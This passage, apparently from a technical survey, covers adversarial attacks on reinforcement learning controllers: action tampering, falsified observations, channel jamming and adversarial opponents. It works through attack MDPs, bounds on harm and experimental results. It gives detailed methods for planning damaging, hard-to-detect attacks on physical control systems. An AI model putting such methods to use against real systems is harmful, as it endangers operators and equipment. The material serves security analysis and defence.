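A controller's memory matters to an attacker who cannot infer it from the current pair. Suppose a controller orders maintenance until it has found the machine degraded three times in a row, then orders skips until the machine is normal again. The reward depends on the intended action, so a degraded machine earns 0 while the controller orders maintenance and 1 once it switches to skips.

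The attacker wants the machine to stay degraded while the controller keeps ordering maintenance. It should delete the order when the machine is normal, delete the next one, and let the third through. The machine becomes normal just before the controller would stop ordering maintenance, and the cycle starts again. The controller earns 2 every third step, so its value is $2/(1 - 0.9^3) = 7.38$.

An attacker who looks only at the pair can't carry out this plan, because the plan deletes the order at (degraded, maintain) the first time but not the second. The attacker's best deterministic stationary attack is to send "maintain" when the controller orders a skip, which leaves the controller with a value of 7.94. Deleting every maintenance order and leaving skips alone is worse for the attacker, because the controller then stops paying for maintenance and gets 9.29.

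As before, the solution is to add the controller's memory to the attacker's state. In the construction by McMahan and colleagues, a known rule updates this memory with each new observation, order or reward, so the attacker can keep its own copy. The attacker needs only the part of the past that the controller uses, not the full record of states and orders. For this controller, that is the number of times in a row it has found the machine degraded, counted up to three.

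### Controllers that learn

In principle, the same fix works for a controller that learns, but the controller's estimates of how good each action is can take a huge or infinite number of values. The attacker also has to plan for how each alteration will affect everything the controller does later.

Liu and Lai (2021) study this problem in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*. They count the altered actions and the steps on which the learner departs from the attacker's target policy. They describe finding the exact minimum of these counts as "challenging" and instead design simple attacks with proven bounds. Their results show how little tampering is enough, but do not identify the best attack.

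An obvious attack is to swap the target action and the truly optimal action whenever the learner picks either. The learner comes to see the target as optimal, but the attacker must keep swapping forever, and the learner's expected reward doesn't fall. Liu and Lai's attacker leaves the target action alone and makes all the others look bad. Whenever the learner picks another action, an attacker who knows the system replaces it with the action that would be worst if the target policy were followed from then on. This requires that the target policy not be the worst choice in any state, because otherwise the attacker would have no worse action to send.

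An attacker that doesn't know the system needs both memory and randomness to find out which action is worst. It keeps an estimate of the value of each action at each step, with a margin of error. In runs of $H$ steps, when the learner picks a non-target action, the attacker substitutes the target action with probability $1 - 1/H$. With probability $1/H$, it tries the action that could be worst according to its estimates. This randomization keeps most of the data close to what the target policy would produce. The attacker weights its data to correct for the remaining difference, and with these probabilities the product of the weights over a run never exceeds $e \approx 2.72$. If it tried the worst-looking action more often, the weights could grow and make its estimates too noisy.

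In simulations with ten states, five actions and a billion runs of ten steps each, both the tampering and the learner's departures from the target grew only logarithmically with the total number of steps. The attacker's table had 500 entries, one for each combination of state, action and step within a run.

Zhang and colleagues study how much an attacker who alters rewards gains from seeing the table that records what the learner has learned. They compare attacks that respond to this table with attacks that look only at the latest transition. Their fast attack works on one target state at a time, using the table to steer the learner there without undoing what the attack has already taught it. The number of steps before the learner adopts the target policy grows at most polynomially with the number of states, while the bound for the attack that ignores the table is exponential. But the fast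 attack needs larger changes to the rewards, and its polynomial bound holds only for a small number of target states. The exponential bound is an upper bound for one particular attack, so by itself it doesn't prove that every attack without access to the table is slow.

### Attackers who cannot see the full state

An attacker on the action channel might see the controller's orders but not the sensor readings. Suppose a machine's controller always orders maintenance, so its orders reveal nothing about the machine's condition. An engineer inspects the machine whenever it is degraded. If the attacker deletes an order during an inspection, the engineer restores the order and permanently locks the channel.

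An attacker that remembers its last action can still do as much harm as one that sees the machine. It knows that its last deletion degraded the machine, so it lets the next order through and then deletes another. With intended-action reward, this lowers the controller's value to 10.5. An attacker without memory must follow the same rule at every step. If it always deletes, the engineer locks the channel at step 1 and the controller's value is 18.2. If it randomises, its best rule is to delete each order with probability 0.35, which lowers the value only to 17.3.

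In a less predictable system, one remembered action does not determine the state, and the attacker needs a belief. A belief $b_t(s)$ is the probability that the system is in state $s$, given the orders the attacker has seen and the actions it has sent. After the attacker sends $\bar a_t$ and sees the next order $a_{t+1}$, Bayes' rule gives

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \frac{\pi(a_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, \bar a_t)\, b_t(s)}{\sum_{z} \pi(a_{t+1} \mid z) \sum_s P(z \mid s, \bar a_t)\, b_t(s)}.$$

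The controller's policy enters the formula because the controller's orders are evidence of what it has observed. Suppose a normal machine that misses maintenance has a 0.5 probability of degrading, and the controller orders maintenance with probability 0.9 when the machine is degraded and 0.5 when it is normal. An attacker who has just deleted a maintenance order for a normal machine assigns probability 0.5 to the machine now being degraded. If the next order is to perform maintenance, that probability rises to $0.45/0.70 = 0.64$. If the next order is to skip maintenance, it falls to $0.05/0.30 = 0.17$.

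The attacker now faces a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its belief and the current order contain everything it needs from the past, so a deterministic stationary attack based on them is optimal. But even when the machine has only two states, the attacker can have infinitely many beliefs, and finding the best attack can be intractable.

McMahan and colleagues prove a hardness result of this kind for a defender whose observations an attacker can falsify. They turn an arbitrary POMDP into a defence problem by having the attacker show the defender exactly what the POMDP would have shown. A similar construction works for an attacker who tampers with actions. The controller's order in each state encodes the POMDP's observation, and the attacker sees only these orders but chooses every executed action. Finding the attacker's best policy is then the same as solving the original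 POMDP, so in the worst case an attacker with partial observations faces a problem as hard as any POMDP.

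## How is the worst attack found, and how much harm can it do?

A designer who knows the system's transition probabilities can solve the attack MDP before an attack happens. The solution gives the lowest value a given controller can have under tampering, and an attack that achieves it. For the controller that always orders maintenance, starting from a normal machine, that value is 2 with intended-action reward and 12 with executed-action reward. The designer can repeat the calculation for another controller, or for a tighter per-step limit, to see how much a guard on the action channel would help. The answer is exact for the model, but any error in the transition probabilities or the assumed access carries over to it.

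If the system is too large to solve, or nobody knows its probabilities, the designer can only bound the worst-case harm. A theorem can give an upper bound, and the damage done by a successful attack gives a lower bound.

### Planning with a known model

Russo and Proutiere recommend value iteration or policy iteration for an attacker who knows the system and the controller's policy. Policy iteration finds the attacker's optimal values exactly in a finite number of rounds, while value iteration may only approach them. Each round of policy iteration computes the value of the current attack by solving a set of linear equations, then changes the attack at any pair where executing a different action and then following the current attack would be worth more. The attack is optimal when no such change helps.

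Suppose the controller always orders maintenance, the reward depends on the executed action, and the first attack never tampers. That attack is worth −20 to the attacker from a normal machine and −18 from a degraded one. Changing one order to "skip" and then not tampering again would be worth $-3 + 0.9 \times (-18) = -19.2$ from normal and $-1 + 0.9 \times (-18) = -17.2$ from degraded. Both values are higher, so the second attack always sends "skip", which is worth −12 from normal and −10 from degraded. Repeating the comparison gives no further improvement.

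The attack MDP has $|S||A|$ states and $|A|$ actions, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of system states and actions. A round of value iteration that goes through every pair, executed action and next pair has $|S|^2|A|^3$ terms to add up. A quicker method uses the fact that the next state does not depend on the intended action. Let $W(s')$ be the average of the attacker's values in state $s'$ over the controller's possible orders. The attacker computes

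$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \bar a)\, W(s')$$

once for each $s$ and $\bar a$, which takes $|S|^2|A|$ terms, and then compares the $|A|$ options in each pair, which takes another $|S||A|^2$. For a system with 100 states and 10 actions, this reduces the work from 10 million terms to about 110,000. Policy iteration benefits too, because it has to solve only 100 linear equations per round instead of 1,000. Solving them by ordinary elimination takes time proportional to the cube of their number, so that step becomes about 1,000 times faster.

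Linear programming finds the same values in one calculation. It minimises the sum of $\bar V(s,a)$ over all pairs, subject to

$$\bar V(s,a) \;\ge\; \bar r(s,a,\bar a) + \bar\gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\bar a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, \bar V(s',a') \quad \text{for all } s, a, \bar a.$$

There are $|S||A|$ unknowns and $|S||A|^2$ constraints. For each pair, an optimal attack sends an action whose constraint holds with equality. For the machine, these are the two constraints for "skip", which again give −12 and −10.

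This is the dual of the linear programme for an attacker with a limit on average tampering, but with that limit removed. The dual form is convenient when the attacker has a further constraint. Russo and Proutiere use it to find the most damaging attack within a limit on detectability, and to find the least detectable attack that keeps the controller's average reward at or below a chosen level. A designer can use the second calculation to compare how detectable an attack must be to cause the same loss to different controllers.

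### What "polynomial" covers

McMahan and colleagues prove that an optimal attack takes polynomial time to plan, and claim that an attacker can learn one from a polynomial number of samples. The controller's policy must be fixed. If the attacker can alter rewards, there must also be finitely many possible reward values, because the attacker's state then includes the reward. An attack on actions alone does not need this second condition.

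"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the tables that describe the system. A drone with 12 measured quantities, each rounded to one of 10 levels, has $10^{12}$ states, so even writing out its table is impractical.

One way round this is to assume that the transition probabilities have a simpler structure. In a linear MDP,

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = f(s,a) \cdot m(s'),$$

where $f(s,a)$ is a known list of $d$ features and $m(s')$ is a list of $d$ weights. The reward is also linear in the features. McMahan and colleagues show that if the system and the controller's policy are both linear in this sense, so is the attack MDP, with at most one more feature than the larger of the two. The cost of standard methods for linear MDPs then depends on the number of features instead of the number of states.

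For attacks on actions alone, the condition on the policy is unnecessary. Substituting the formula into the attack MDP's transition law gives

$$P^{\pi}(s',a' \mid s,a,\bar a) = f(s,\bar a) \cdot \big[\pi(a' \mid s')\, m(s')\big].$$

The controller's policy changes the weights but not the features, so it can be any fixed policy that depends only on the state. A reward that depends on the intended action adds at most one feature.

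### Learning from interaction

An attacker who does not know the probabilities can use Q-learning, one of the methods that Russo and Proutiere suggest. It keeps an estimate $Q(s,a,\bar a)$ of what each executed action is worth in each pair. After sending $\bar a$, receiving reward $\bar r$ and seeing the next pair $(s',a')$, the attacker moves the estimate part of the way towards

$$\bar r + \bar\gamma \max_{b} Q(s',a',b).$$

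With executed-action reward, the machine's attacker has to try an action that at first looks like a mistake. Sending "skip" to a normal machine earns −3, whereas letting maintenance through earns −2. The skip turns out to be better only once the estimates for the degraded machine have improved. An attacker who stops experimenting too soon may therefore settle for not tampering.

An attacker that knows the reward function can learn faster. The next state depends only on $s$ and $\bar a$, so one observation gives information about the future whichever action the controller intended. The attacker can estimate the future value of each pair $(s, \bar a)$ and add the immediate reward, which it can calculate. With 100 states and 10 actions, it then needs 1,000 estimates instead of 10,000.

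McMahan and colleagues base the number of samples needed on an earlier result about learning with a generative model, which is a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner names. An attacker with a simulator or a stolen copy of the whole system would have such a model. An attacker on a live system would first have to steer the system into each state they wanted to study, and some states might be hard to reach. Sample bounds of this type also guarantee only that, with high probability, the attack found is close to optimal.

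### An upper bound on the loss

Russo and Proutiere bound the harm without solving the attack MDP. Suppose that the reward depends on the intended action and never exceeds $R^{\star}$ in absolute size. Then, for any starting state and any attack $\phi$,

$$\big|V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\phi \circ \pi}(s)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma R^{\star}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, D, \qquad D = \max_{s,a,\bar a} \big\lVert P(\cdot \mid s,a) - P(\cdot \mid s,\bar a)\big\rVert_{TV}.$$

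The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. $D$ therefore measures how much replacing a single action can change the next state.

The proof compares one step with and without the attack. The controller draws its order from the same probabilities in both cases, so the immediate rewards cancel, leaving

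$$V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\phi\circ\pi}(s) = \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s'} \big(P(s' \mid s,a) - P(s' \mid s,\bar a)\big) V^{\pi}(s') + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\bar a)\big(V^{\pi}(s') - V^{\phi\circ\pi}(s')\big)\Big].$$

The first sum is the harm from landing in a different state, and the second is the harm from later tampering. For the first, the proof uses a standard inequality, which *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) also lists among its tools. The averages of a function under two distributions differ by at most twice the function's largest absolute value times the total variation distance. Since $V^{\pi}$ is at most $R^{\star}/(1-\gamma)$ in size, the first sum is at most $2R^{\star}D/(1-\gamma)$. If $\Delta$ is the largest loss or gain from any starting state, the second sum is at most $\Delta$, so

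$$\Delta \le \frac{2\gamma R^{\star}}{1-\gamma}\,D + \gamma \Delta,$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound.

For the machine, $R^{\star} = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and $D = 1$ because maintaining and skipping always lead to different states. The bound is $2 \times 0.9 \times 3/0.01 = 540$, while the true loss for the controller that always orders maintenance is 18.

A much simpler argument gives a tighter bound here. The attack cannot change the first reward, and it can change each later one by at most $2R^{\star}$. The total change is therefore at most $2\gamma R^{\star}/(1-\gamma) = 54$, whatever the system does. Russo and Proutiere's bound equals this one multiplied by $D/(1-\gamma)$, so theirs is tighter only when $D < 1-\gamma$. That requires a distance below 0.1 for the machine and below 0.05 for their warehouse, where the discount factor is 0.95.

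Work on imperfect models uses a similar bound, the "simulation lemma", which limits the error in a predicted value when the model's transitions and rewards are slightly wrong. The lemma applies to an attacked system because the designer predicted the controller's value from $P$, while the system follows $P^{\phi}$. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) improves the lemma to a bound that is tight, including its constants, and grows less than proportionally with the transition error.

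A short argument shows the same slower growth for attacks. Run the attacked and unattacked systems side by side from the same state, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. While they are in the same state, they receive the same order and earn the same reward, and they separate at the next step with probability at most $D$. The chance that they have separated by step $t$ is therefore at most $1-(1-D)^t$. After that, their rewards can differ by at most $2R^{\star}$ per step, so the loss is at most

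$$2R^{\star} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(1-(1-D)^t\big) = \frac{2\gamma R^{\star} D}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma(1-D)\big)}.$$

This bound is never worse than either of the other two. To compare them, suppose maintenance leaves the machine normal with probability $(1+D)/2$ and skipping it does so with probability $(1-D)/2$. The original machine has $D=1$. The trivial bound is 54 in every row.

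| $D$ | Russo and Proutiere's bound | Side-by-side bound | True worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 28.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 270 | 49.1 | 9 |
| 1 | 540 | 54 | 18 |

At $D = 0.02$, Russo and Proutiere's bound is five times better than the trivial one but still 30 times the true loss. The excess comes from the step in the proof that allows $V^{\pi}$ to vary between $-30$ and $30$. The controller's actual values on the original machine are 20 and 18. Replacing $2R^{\star}/(1-\gamma) = 60$ with the difference between the highest and lowest value, which is 2, gives a bound of $0.9 \times 2 \times D/0.1 = 18D$, which is exactly the true loss here. To use this version, the designer needs the controller's values without an attack, which are easy to compute from the same model.

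When the reward depends on the executed action, the immediate rewards no longer cancel, so the bound needs an extra term equal to the largest possible change in one step's reward, divided by $1-\gamma$. For the machine, this term raises the bound from 540 to 550, although the true loss falls to 8.

Russo and Proutiere note that the controller's policy does not appear in their bound, and take this as a sign that the loss depends mostly on the system, that a robust policy may not exist, and that detecting attacks may be the better defence. But an upper bound can omit the policy because it is loose. With intended-action reward, the worst attack on a normal machine causes losses of 18, 9, 12.8 and 0 for the four deterministic controllers, while the bound is 540 for all of them. The sharper version of the bound depends on the policy through its values. Their conclusion is better supported when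 the reward depends on the executed action and the attacker has no per-step limit, because the attacker can then reduce every controller to the same value.

### One-step and sequential attacks

A sequential attack takes into account that the attacker can tamper again. On the maintenance machine with executed-action reward, an attacker who minimises the immediate reward does no harm, but one guided by the controller's Q-values already finds the best attack. On other machines, the Q-values are not enough to find it.

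Suppose that a machine tolerates one missed maintenance but breaks for good after two in a row. It earns 2 on a step with maintenance, 3 on a step without it, and nothing once broken. A cautious controller orders maintenance at every step, which is worth 20 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the attacker deleted one order and then stopped, the return would rise to $3 + 0.9 \times 20 = 21$. This is the Q-value that the one-step attacker uses, so it deletes nothing. A sequential attacker deletes two orders in a row, which breaks the machine and reduces the return to $3 + 0.9 \times 3 = 5.7$.

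Lee and colleagues compared myopic and look-ahead attacks, and also found that planning ahead did more damage. Both attackers know the internals of the controller's neural network and use gradients to choose their alterations. The look-ahead attacker divides its budget between steps and between the parts of each action. Because it optimises an approximate reward over a limited window, it may not do the worst possible damage.

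### Harm in experiments

Russo and Proutiere's warehouse is small enough for exact planning. They compared three attacks on its best ordering policy, averaging over 100 simulations. One could change each order by at most a fixed number of items, one was penalised for detectability, and one randomised within a limit on detectability. The randomised attack reduced the controller's reward more and was harder to detect. When they tuned the attacks to do similar damage, the optimal detector took roughly three times as long to flag the randomised attack as the one limited to three items per step. The penalty gave the attacker much less control, because as they varied its size, the long-run rate at which evidence of the attack accumulated was always either about 0.56 or zero.

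They also attacked a simulated linear system with two state variables, using an attacker that weighed damage against detectability. As the weight on damage rose towards about 0.373, the attack drove the system towards instability, and both the disturbance and the evidence of tampering grew.

For more complicated systems, researchers have trained attackers by reinforcement learning. *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) used two simulated robots that drive to randomly placed goals. The attacker adds a perturbation to each command and earns a reward for bringing the robot closer to a different goal. It needs a working copy of the controller to practise on, but no access to the weights of the controller's network. Each robot and each attacker trained for 5 million steps.

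One version of the attacker was trained with the robot's sensor readings, its commands and the distance to the attacker's goal, and the other with only the commands and that distance. The table gives the average number of goals the robot reached in 1,000 steps when the two goals were at least 0.5 apart.

| Robot | What the attacker sees | Attacker's goals reached | Controller's goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
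| Simple robot | Sensors and commands | 6.22 | 2.66 |
| Simple robot | Commands only | 11.12 | 0.78 |
| Two-wheeled car | Sensors and commands | 1.46 | 3.62 |
| Two-wheeled car | Commands only | 5.46 | 4.74 |

The attacker without sensor access did better on both robots. An optimal attacker with sensor access would do at least as well, because it could ignore the sensors and copy the other attacker. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra inputs acted as noise during training. On the simple robot, only two of the five attackers with sensor access learned to earn high rewards, compared with four of the five without it. A designer who had tested only attackers with sensor access would have greatly underestimated the danger. A learned attack gives only a lower bound on the possible harm, so a failed attack does not show that the controller is safe.

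In tests on 20 versions of the car's controller, the attackers also had more trouble diverting those that often gave the largest or smallest possible command. Lee and colleagues point out that this design is unattractive because constant switching between extremes wears out physical parts.

An attacker may need little access. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker that can jam the channel but cannot forge commands. When the channel is jammed, the actuator keeps applying the last command it received. In the attack MDP, this limits the executed action at each step to either the new command or the old one, so the attacker's state must include the command the actuator is holding.

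The simulations covered a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a small quadrotor, each with four fixed controllers. One was a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard feedback rule that updates its command at every time step. The other three had been trained by reinforcement learning to update less often. The attacker was also trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for destabilising the system and penalties for jamming. It was compared with a one-step rule that jams for as long as possible whenever holding the old command for one more time step would make the system less stable.

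The learned attacker crashed all 12 combinations in every test run, although one of the cart's controllers failed in 31% of runs even without jamming. The results against the linear-quadratic regulator are below, with jamming times averaged over the runs that ended in a crash.

| System | Learned attack: crashes | Jamming per crash | One-step rule: crashes | Jamming per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
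| Pendulum | 100% | 1.14 s | 87% | 1.08 s |
| Cart and pole | 100% | 0.88 s | 95% | 0.89 s |
| Quadrotor | 100% | 0.76 s | 58% | 2.07 s |

Planning ahead made little difference to the jamming time on the first two systems. On the quadrotor, which can fail by tilting too far or by drifting too far in either of two directions, the learned attacker gained a lot by timing its jamming. In a separate test on one of the quadrotor's learned controllers, the attacker still crashed the quadrotor in every run when it had no velocity readings, or when the noise in its observations was larger than the typical starting values.

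These attacks were not optimal either. Against two of the quadrotor's learned controllers, a fixed pattern of bursts that ignored the state needed 0.60 and 0.64 seconds of jamming per crash, compared with 1.07 and 1.24 for the learned attacker. Haroon and colleagues attribute this to a reward that encouraged jamming even when the system was close to equilibrium.

They also prove a limit in the other direction, on how little jamming can cause a crash. Let $V_0$ measure how far the system starts from equilibrium and $V_{\text{crit}}$ how far it has to go before it can crash. If one jammed tick multiplies this measure by at most $G^2$, where $G > 1$, then a crash takes at least

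$$\frac{\ln(V_{\text{crit}}/V_0)}{2 \ln G}$$

jammed ticks. The result applies to a linear approximation of each system, with the held command at its equilibrium value. It gives minimums of 9 ticks for the pendulum, 3 for the cart and 5 for the quadrotor, while the learned attacker used about 23, 22 and 19 on average against the linear-quadratic regulator. Part of the gap arises because the minimum allows for the worst direction of motion at every tick, which a typical run does not follow. A better attack might close some of the rest.

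## How does the model compare with other attacks in adversarial reinforcement learning?

Attacks that don't tamper with the action channel can also be modelled by fixing the controller's policy and treating it as part of the system. An attacker may falsify the controller's readings, act in the same world as the controller, or change the system's state directly. In each case the attacker faces an MDP, so the theorem on stationary attacks and the usual solution methods still apply. The models differ mainly in which actions the attacker can make the system receive. An attacker on the action channel with no per-step limit can make the system receive any action with any probability.

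### Falsifying what the controller sees

In an observation attack, the controller receives a false state $s^\dagger$ instead of the true state $s$, and the order it gives in response reaches the system unaltered. Russo and Proutiere modelled this in 2019 in a section headed "The attack MDP", so the name predates both the reward-poisoning work of 2020 and their own paper on the action channel.

This attacker moves earlier in the step. It sees $s$ and picks $s^\dagger$, and only then does the controller draw an action from $\pi(\cdot \mid s^\dagger)$. The attacker's state is therefore $s$ alone, its action is a false state, and the transition law averages over what the controller might do:

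$$P^{\text{obs}}(s' \mid s, s^\dagger) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s^\dagger)\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

The controller responds to the false state, but the system moves from the true one. The intended and executed actions are the same, so the two reward conventions agree.

Russo and Proutiere let the attacker choose any false state within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, allow any set $B(s)$ of false states. (This group is not the one behind the reward-poisoning attack.) The controller's value under the worst attack then satisfies

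$$V(s) = \min_{s^\dagger \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s^\dagger)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The Attack MDPs paper assumes that the attacker's rule is deterministic, stationary and Markov, and leaves attackers with memory to future work. But when the controller's policy is fixed, the theorem for MDPs already shows that an attacker who remembers the past can do no more damage than one who doesn't.

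An observation attack can produce only actions that the policy would take in some allowed false state. Suppose an attacker can show the machine's controller either condition, regardless of the machine's true condition. The table gives the controller's value when the machine starts out normal, with executed-action reward for the action attack and no per-step limit.

| Controller | No attack | Worst observation attack | Worst action attack |
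|---|---|---|---|
| Always maintains | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Maintains only when normal | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Maintains only when degraded | 15.8 | 12 | 12 |
| Never maintains | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Maintains with probability 0.9 when normal, 0.6 when degraded | 18.9 | 16.8 | 12 |

The controller that always maintains acts the same way whatever the reading, so false readings cannot harm it. The controller that maintains only when the reading is normal has the same value without an attack, but loses 8 units under attack because the attacker can make it skip maintenance by reporting that the machine is degraded. In the last row, the attacker reports "degraded" at every step, which raises the probability of a skip only to 0.4.

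The best policy on this machine happens to be immune, but optimal policies aren't always. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state system in which the policy that is optimal without an attack gets no reward once the attacker mixes up the states. Without an attack, a policy that acts at random in all three states gets less reward than the optimal one, but the attack doesn't reduce its reward.

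Without a per-step limit, an attacker on the action channel can copy any observation attack by drawing its own action from $\pi(\cdot \mid s^\dagger)$, so it can do at least as much damage when the reward depends on the executed action. When both attackers face limits, the observation attacker can do more damage. Suppose a warehouse controller orders nothing while it has ten or more items in stock, and otherwise orders enough to reach 30. An attacker who changes a stock reading of 10 to 9 raises the order from 0 to 21, while an attacker who can change each order by at most three items can raise it only to 3.

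The bounds on harm reflect the same difference. For observation attacks, Russo and Proutiere show that the loss is at most

$$\frac{2m}{1-\gamma}\Big(R^\star + \gamma \max_s |V^\pi(s)|\Big), \qquad m = \max_{s}\,\max_{s^\dagger \in B(s)} \big\lVert \pi(\cdot \mid s) - \pi(\cdot \mid s^\dagger)\big\rVert_{TV}.$$

Here $m$ measures how much a false reading can change the controller's action probabilities, whereas their bound for the action channel depends on how much a different action can change the next state. A policy that varies smoothly with the state has a small $m$. For the controller that always maintains, $m$ is zero and the bound based on it is exact. For the controller in the table's last row, $m = 0.3$ and the bound is about 120, although the true loss is only 2.1.

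Much of the early work on observation attacks exploited the fact that neural networks can react sharply to tiny changes in an image. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) separate this weakness from a weakness of the policy itself. Their agent follows an exact table of actions for a small grid instead of using a neural network, and the attacker can report any neighbouring cell as the agent's position. The agent easily reaches its goal without interference, but the optimal attack repeatedly sends it into a trap.

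*Attack MDPs* also describes attackers trained against simulated walking robots. An earlier attack had made two of these robots stop moving and earn less than a tenth of their usual reward. The learned attacker made them run the wrong way, which gave them a large negative reward. It needed no access to the controller's network, because it treated the controller as part of the environment.

### Choosing among action distributions

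An attacker who falsifies camera images has as many possible actions as there are allowed images. Russo and Proutiere noted that against a deterministic controller, a false state matters only through the action it triggers. Two false images that lead the controller to the same action are equally good for the attacker.

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) builds a smaller decision problem on this idea, called the Policy Adversary MDP. The attacker has two parts. A "director" learns by reinforcement learning how the controller's action probabilities should change. At each step, an "actor" then searches for a false state that produces this change, which is an ordinary optimisation problem and involves no learning.

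For a randomised controller, the director chooses a direction $u$, a list with one number for each action. The numbers add up to zero, because raising the probability of one action means lowering that of others. Let $h(s,u)$ be the allowed false state that moves the action probabilities as far as possible in that direction. The transition law is

$$\hat P(s' \mid s, u) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h(s,u))\, P(s' \mid s, a).$$

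If no allowed false state moves the probabilities in that direction, the actor shows the true state. For a deterministic controller, the director chooses a target action, and the actor looks for the false state most likely to trigger it.

In one example, the controller maintains the machine with probability 0.9 when it is normal and 0.6 when it is degraded. The director asks for more skips in both states. When the machine is normal, the actor reports "degraded", which raises the probability of a skip from 0.1 to 0.4. When the machine is degraded, the only false report would make a skip less likely, so the actor reports the true state. The controller's value falls to 16.8, the same as under the best observation attack in the table.

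An attacker who changes the action probabilities in only one state needs to consider only pushing them as far as possible in each direction, or not at all. As the probabilities move along a straight line, the controller's value either keeps rising or keeps falling. If a small push in some direction hurts the controller, a larger push in that direction therefore hurts it at least as much. Sun and colleagues use this property to prove that an optimal director, together with an exact actor, gives an optimal observation attack.

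The optimal damage is thus the same whether the attacker learns false states directly, as Zhang and colleagues proposed, or learns directions, but the two problems are not equally hard to learn. Atari games offer at most 18 actions, while a screen image has thousands of pixels. Sun and colleagues trained both kinds of attacker, for the same number of steps in the Atari games, and measured the controller's average reward.

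| Task | What the controller sees | No attack | Attacker learns false states | Attacker learns directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Images | 21 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | Images | 96 | 94 | 19 |
| Simulated two-legged runner | 17 numbers | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| Simulated four-legged robot | 111 numbers | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |

On images, the attacker that learned false states did almost no harm. On the two-legged runner, it did slightly better than the attacker that learned directions, though results varied enough between runs for the two to overlap. Unlike learning false states directly, learning directions requires the actor to know the controller's policy so that it can search for a suitable false state.

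Sun and colleagues argue that the same framework also covers action attacks, because both kinds of attack replace the controller's policy with another. This is true of the actions the system receives, but the attacks differ in other ways. For example, when the controller maintains only if the machine is normal, an attacker who reports "degraded" and one who deletes maintenance orders can both cause maintenance to be skipped at every step. With intended-action reward, the controller's value is 12 under the false reports but 11 under the deletions, because the controller still issues one maintenance order in the second case, which lowers its reward.

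Deleting an action and falsifying a report also leave different records in the controller's log. After a deletion, the log shows a maintenance order that seems to have failed. A false report leaves no such order because it makes the controller skip maintenance. The machine really does degrade, and the attacker can report its true state from then on. Unless the controller also checks its first reward, everything in the log fits the machine's normal behaviour.

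Their limit for attacks on a randomised controller's actions is also of a different kind. It restricts how far the action probabilities in each state may move, whereas a per-step limit restricts which action may replace the one the controller drew. If the probabilities may move by at most 0.3, the best attack against the controller that always maintains deletes each order with probability 0.3, which lowers the value from 20 to 17.6 with executed-action reward. A deterministic attacker who sees only the current pair must delete every order or none in each state, and so could not harm this controller within the limit. An MDP can still describe the problem if the attacker's action is a distribution over executed actions.

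### Another player in the same world

The attacker in *Adversarial Policies* alters neither the readings nor the orders. It controls an opponent in a two-player game, and both players' moves affect what happens next. If $b$ is the attacker's own move and $T$ gives the probabilities for each pair of moves, then fixing the controller's policy yields

$$P^{\text{game}}(s' \mid s, b) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

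The controller sees the true state, and the system receives exactly the action the controller chose. The attacker can influence the controller's choices only by changing the states it faces.

Tampering with actions is a special case of a game like this, with a different order of play: the attacker sees the controller's move before choosing its own. The controller's move has no physical effect once the attacker has replaced it. In the general game, an opponent can also cause events that none of the controller's actions would have caused. Suppose a second operator can overload the machine, which leaves it degraded even after maintenance. If this operator overloads it at every step, a controller that always maintains earns 2 at first and 0 from then on, for a value of 2. An action attack gives the same value under intended-action reward, but only because the controller loses reward for maintenance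 that never happens, whereas here the maintenance happens and the overload undoes it.

The experiments used simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. A blocker trained in the usual way won 47% of games against one runner. The adversarial blocker won 86%, although it never stood up and didn't try to get in the way. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of its victims' training.

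To find out how the adversarial blocker won, the researchers tested a "masked" runner, which always saw the blocker in a typical starting position. The masked runner beat the adversarial blocker in 99% of games. Masking made the runner worse against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. The adversarial blocker had therefore beaten the unmasked runner through what that runner saw, even though its observations were all accurate.

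Opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1% of games against the runner, so the strange posture alone does not explain the result. The attacker had to find the particular positions that made the policy fail.

The environment's rules restrict such an attacker in ways that wouldn't affect one with access to the sensors. In a wrestling game, a player who falls over loses, so the attacker could not win from the ground and learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against two other victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

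### One model for four kinds of attack

McMahan and colleagues combine several kinds of tampering in a single MDP, which they call a meta-MDP. The attacker can interfere at each of a step's four sub-steps. Between sub-steps, the attacker keeps a record of the current step so far, with any altered values in place of the originals.

| Sub-step | Attacker's record | What the attacker can replace | What happens next |
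|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s$ | The true state | The sensors produce an observation $o$ |
| 2 | $s, o$ | The observation | The controller draws an action $a$ |
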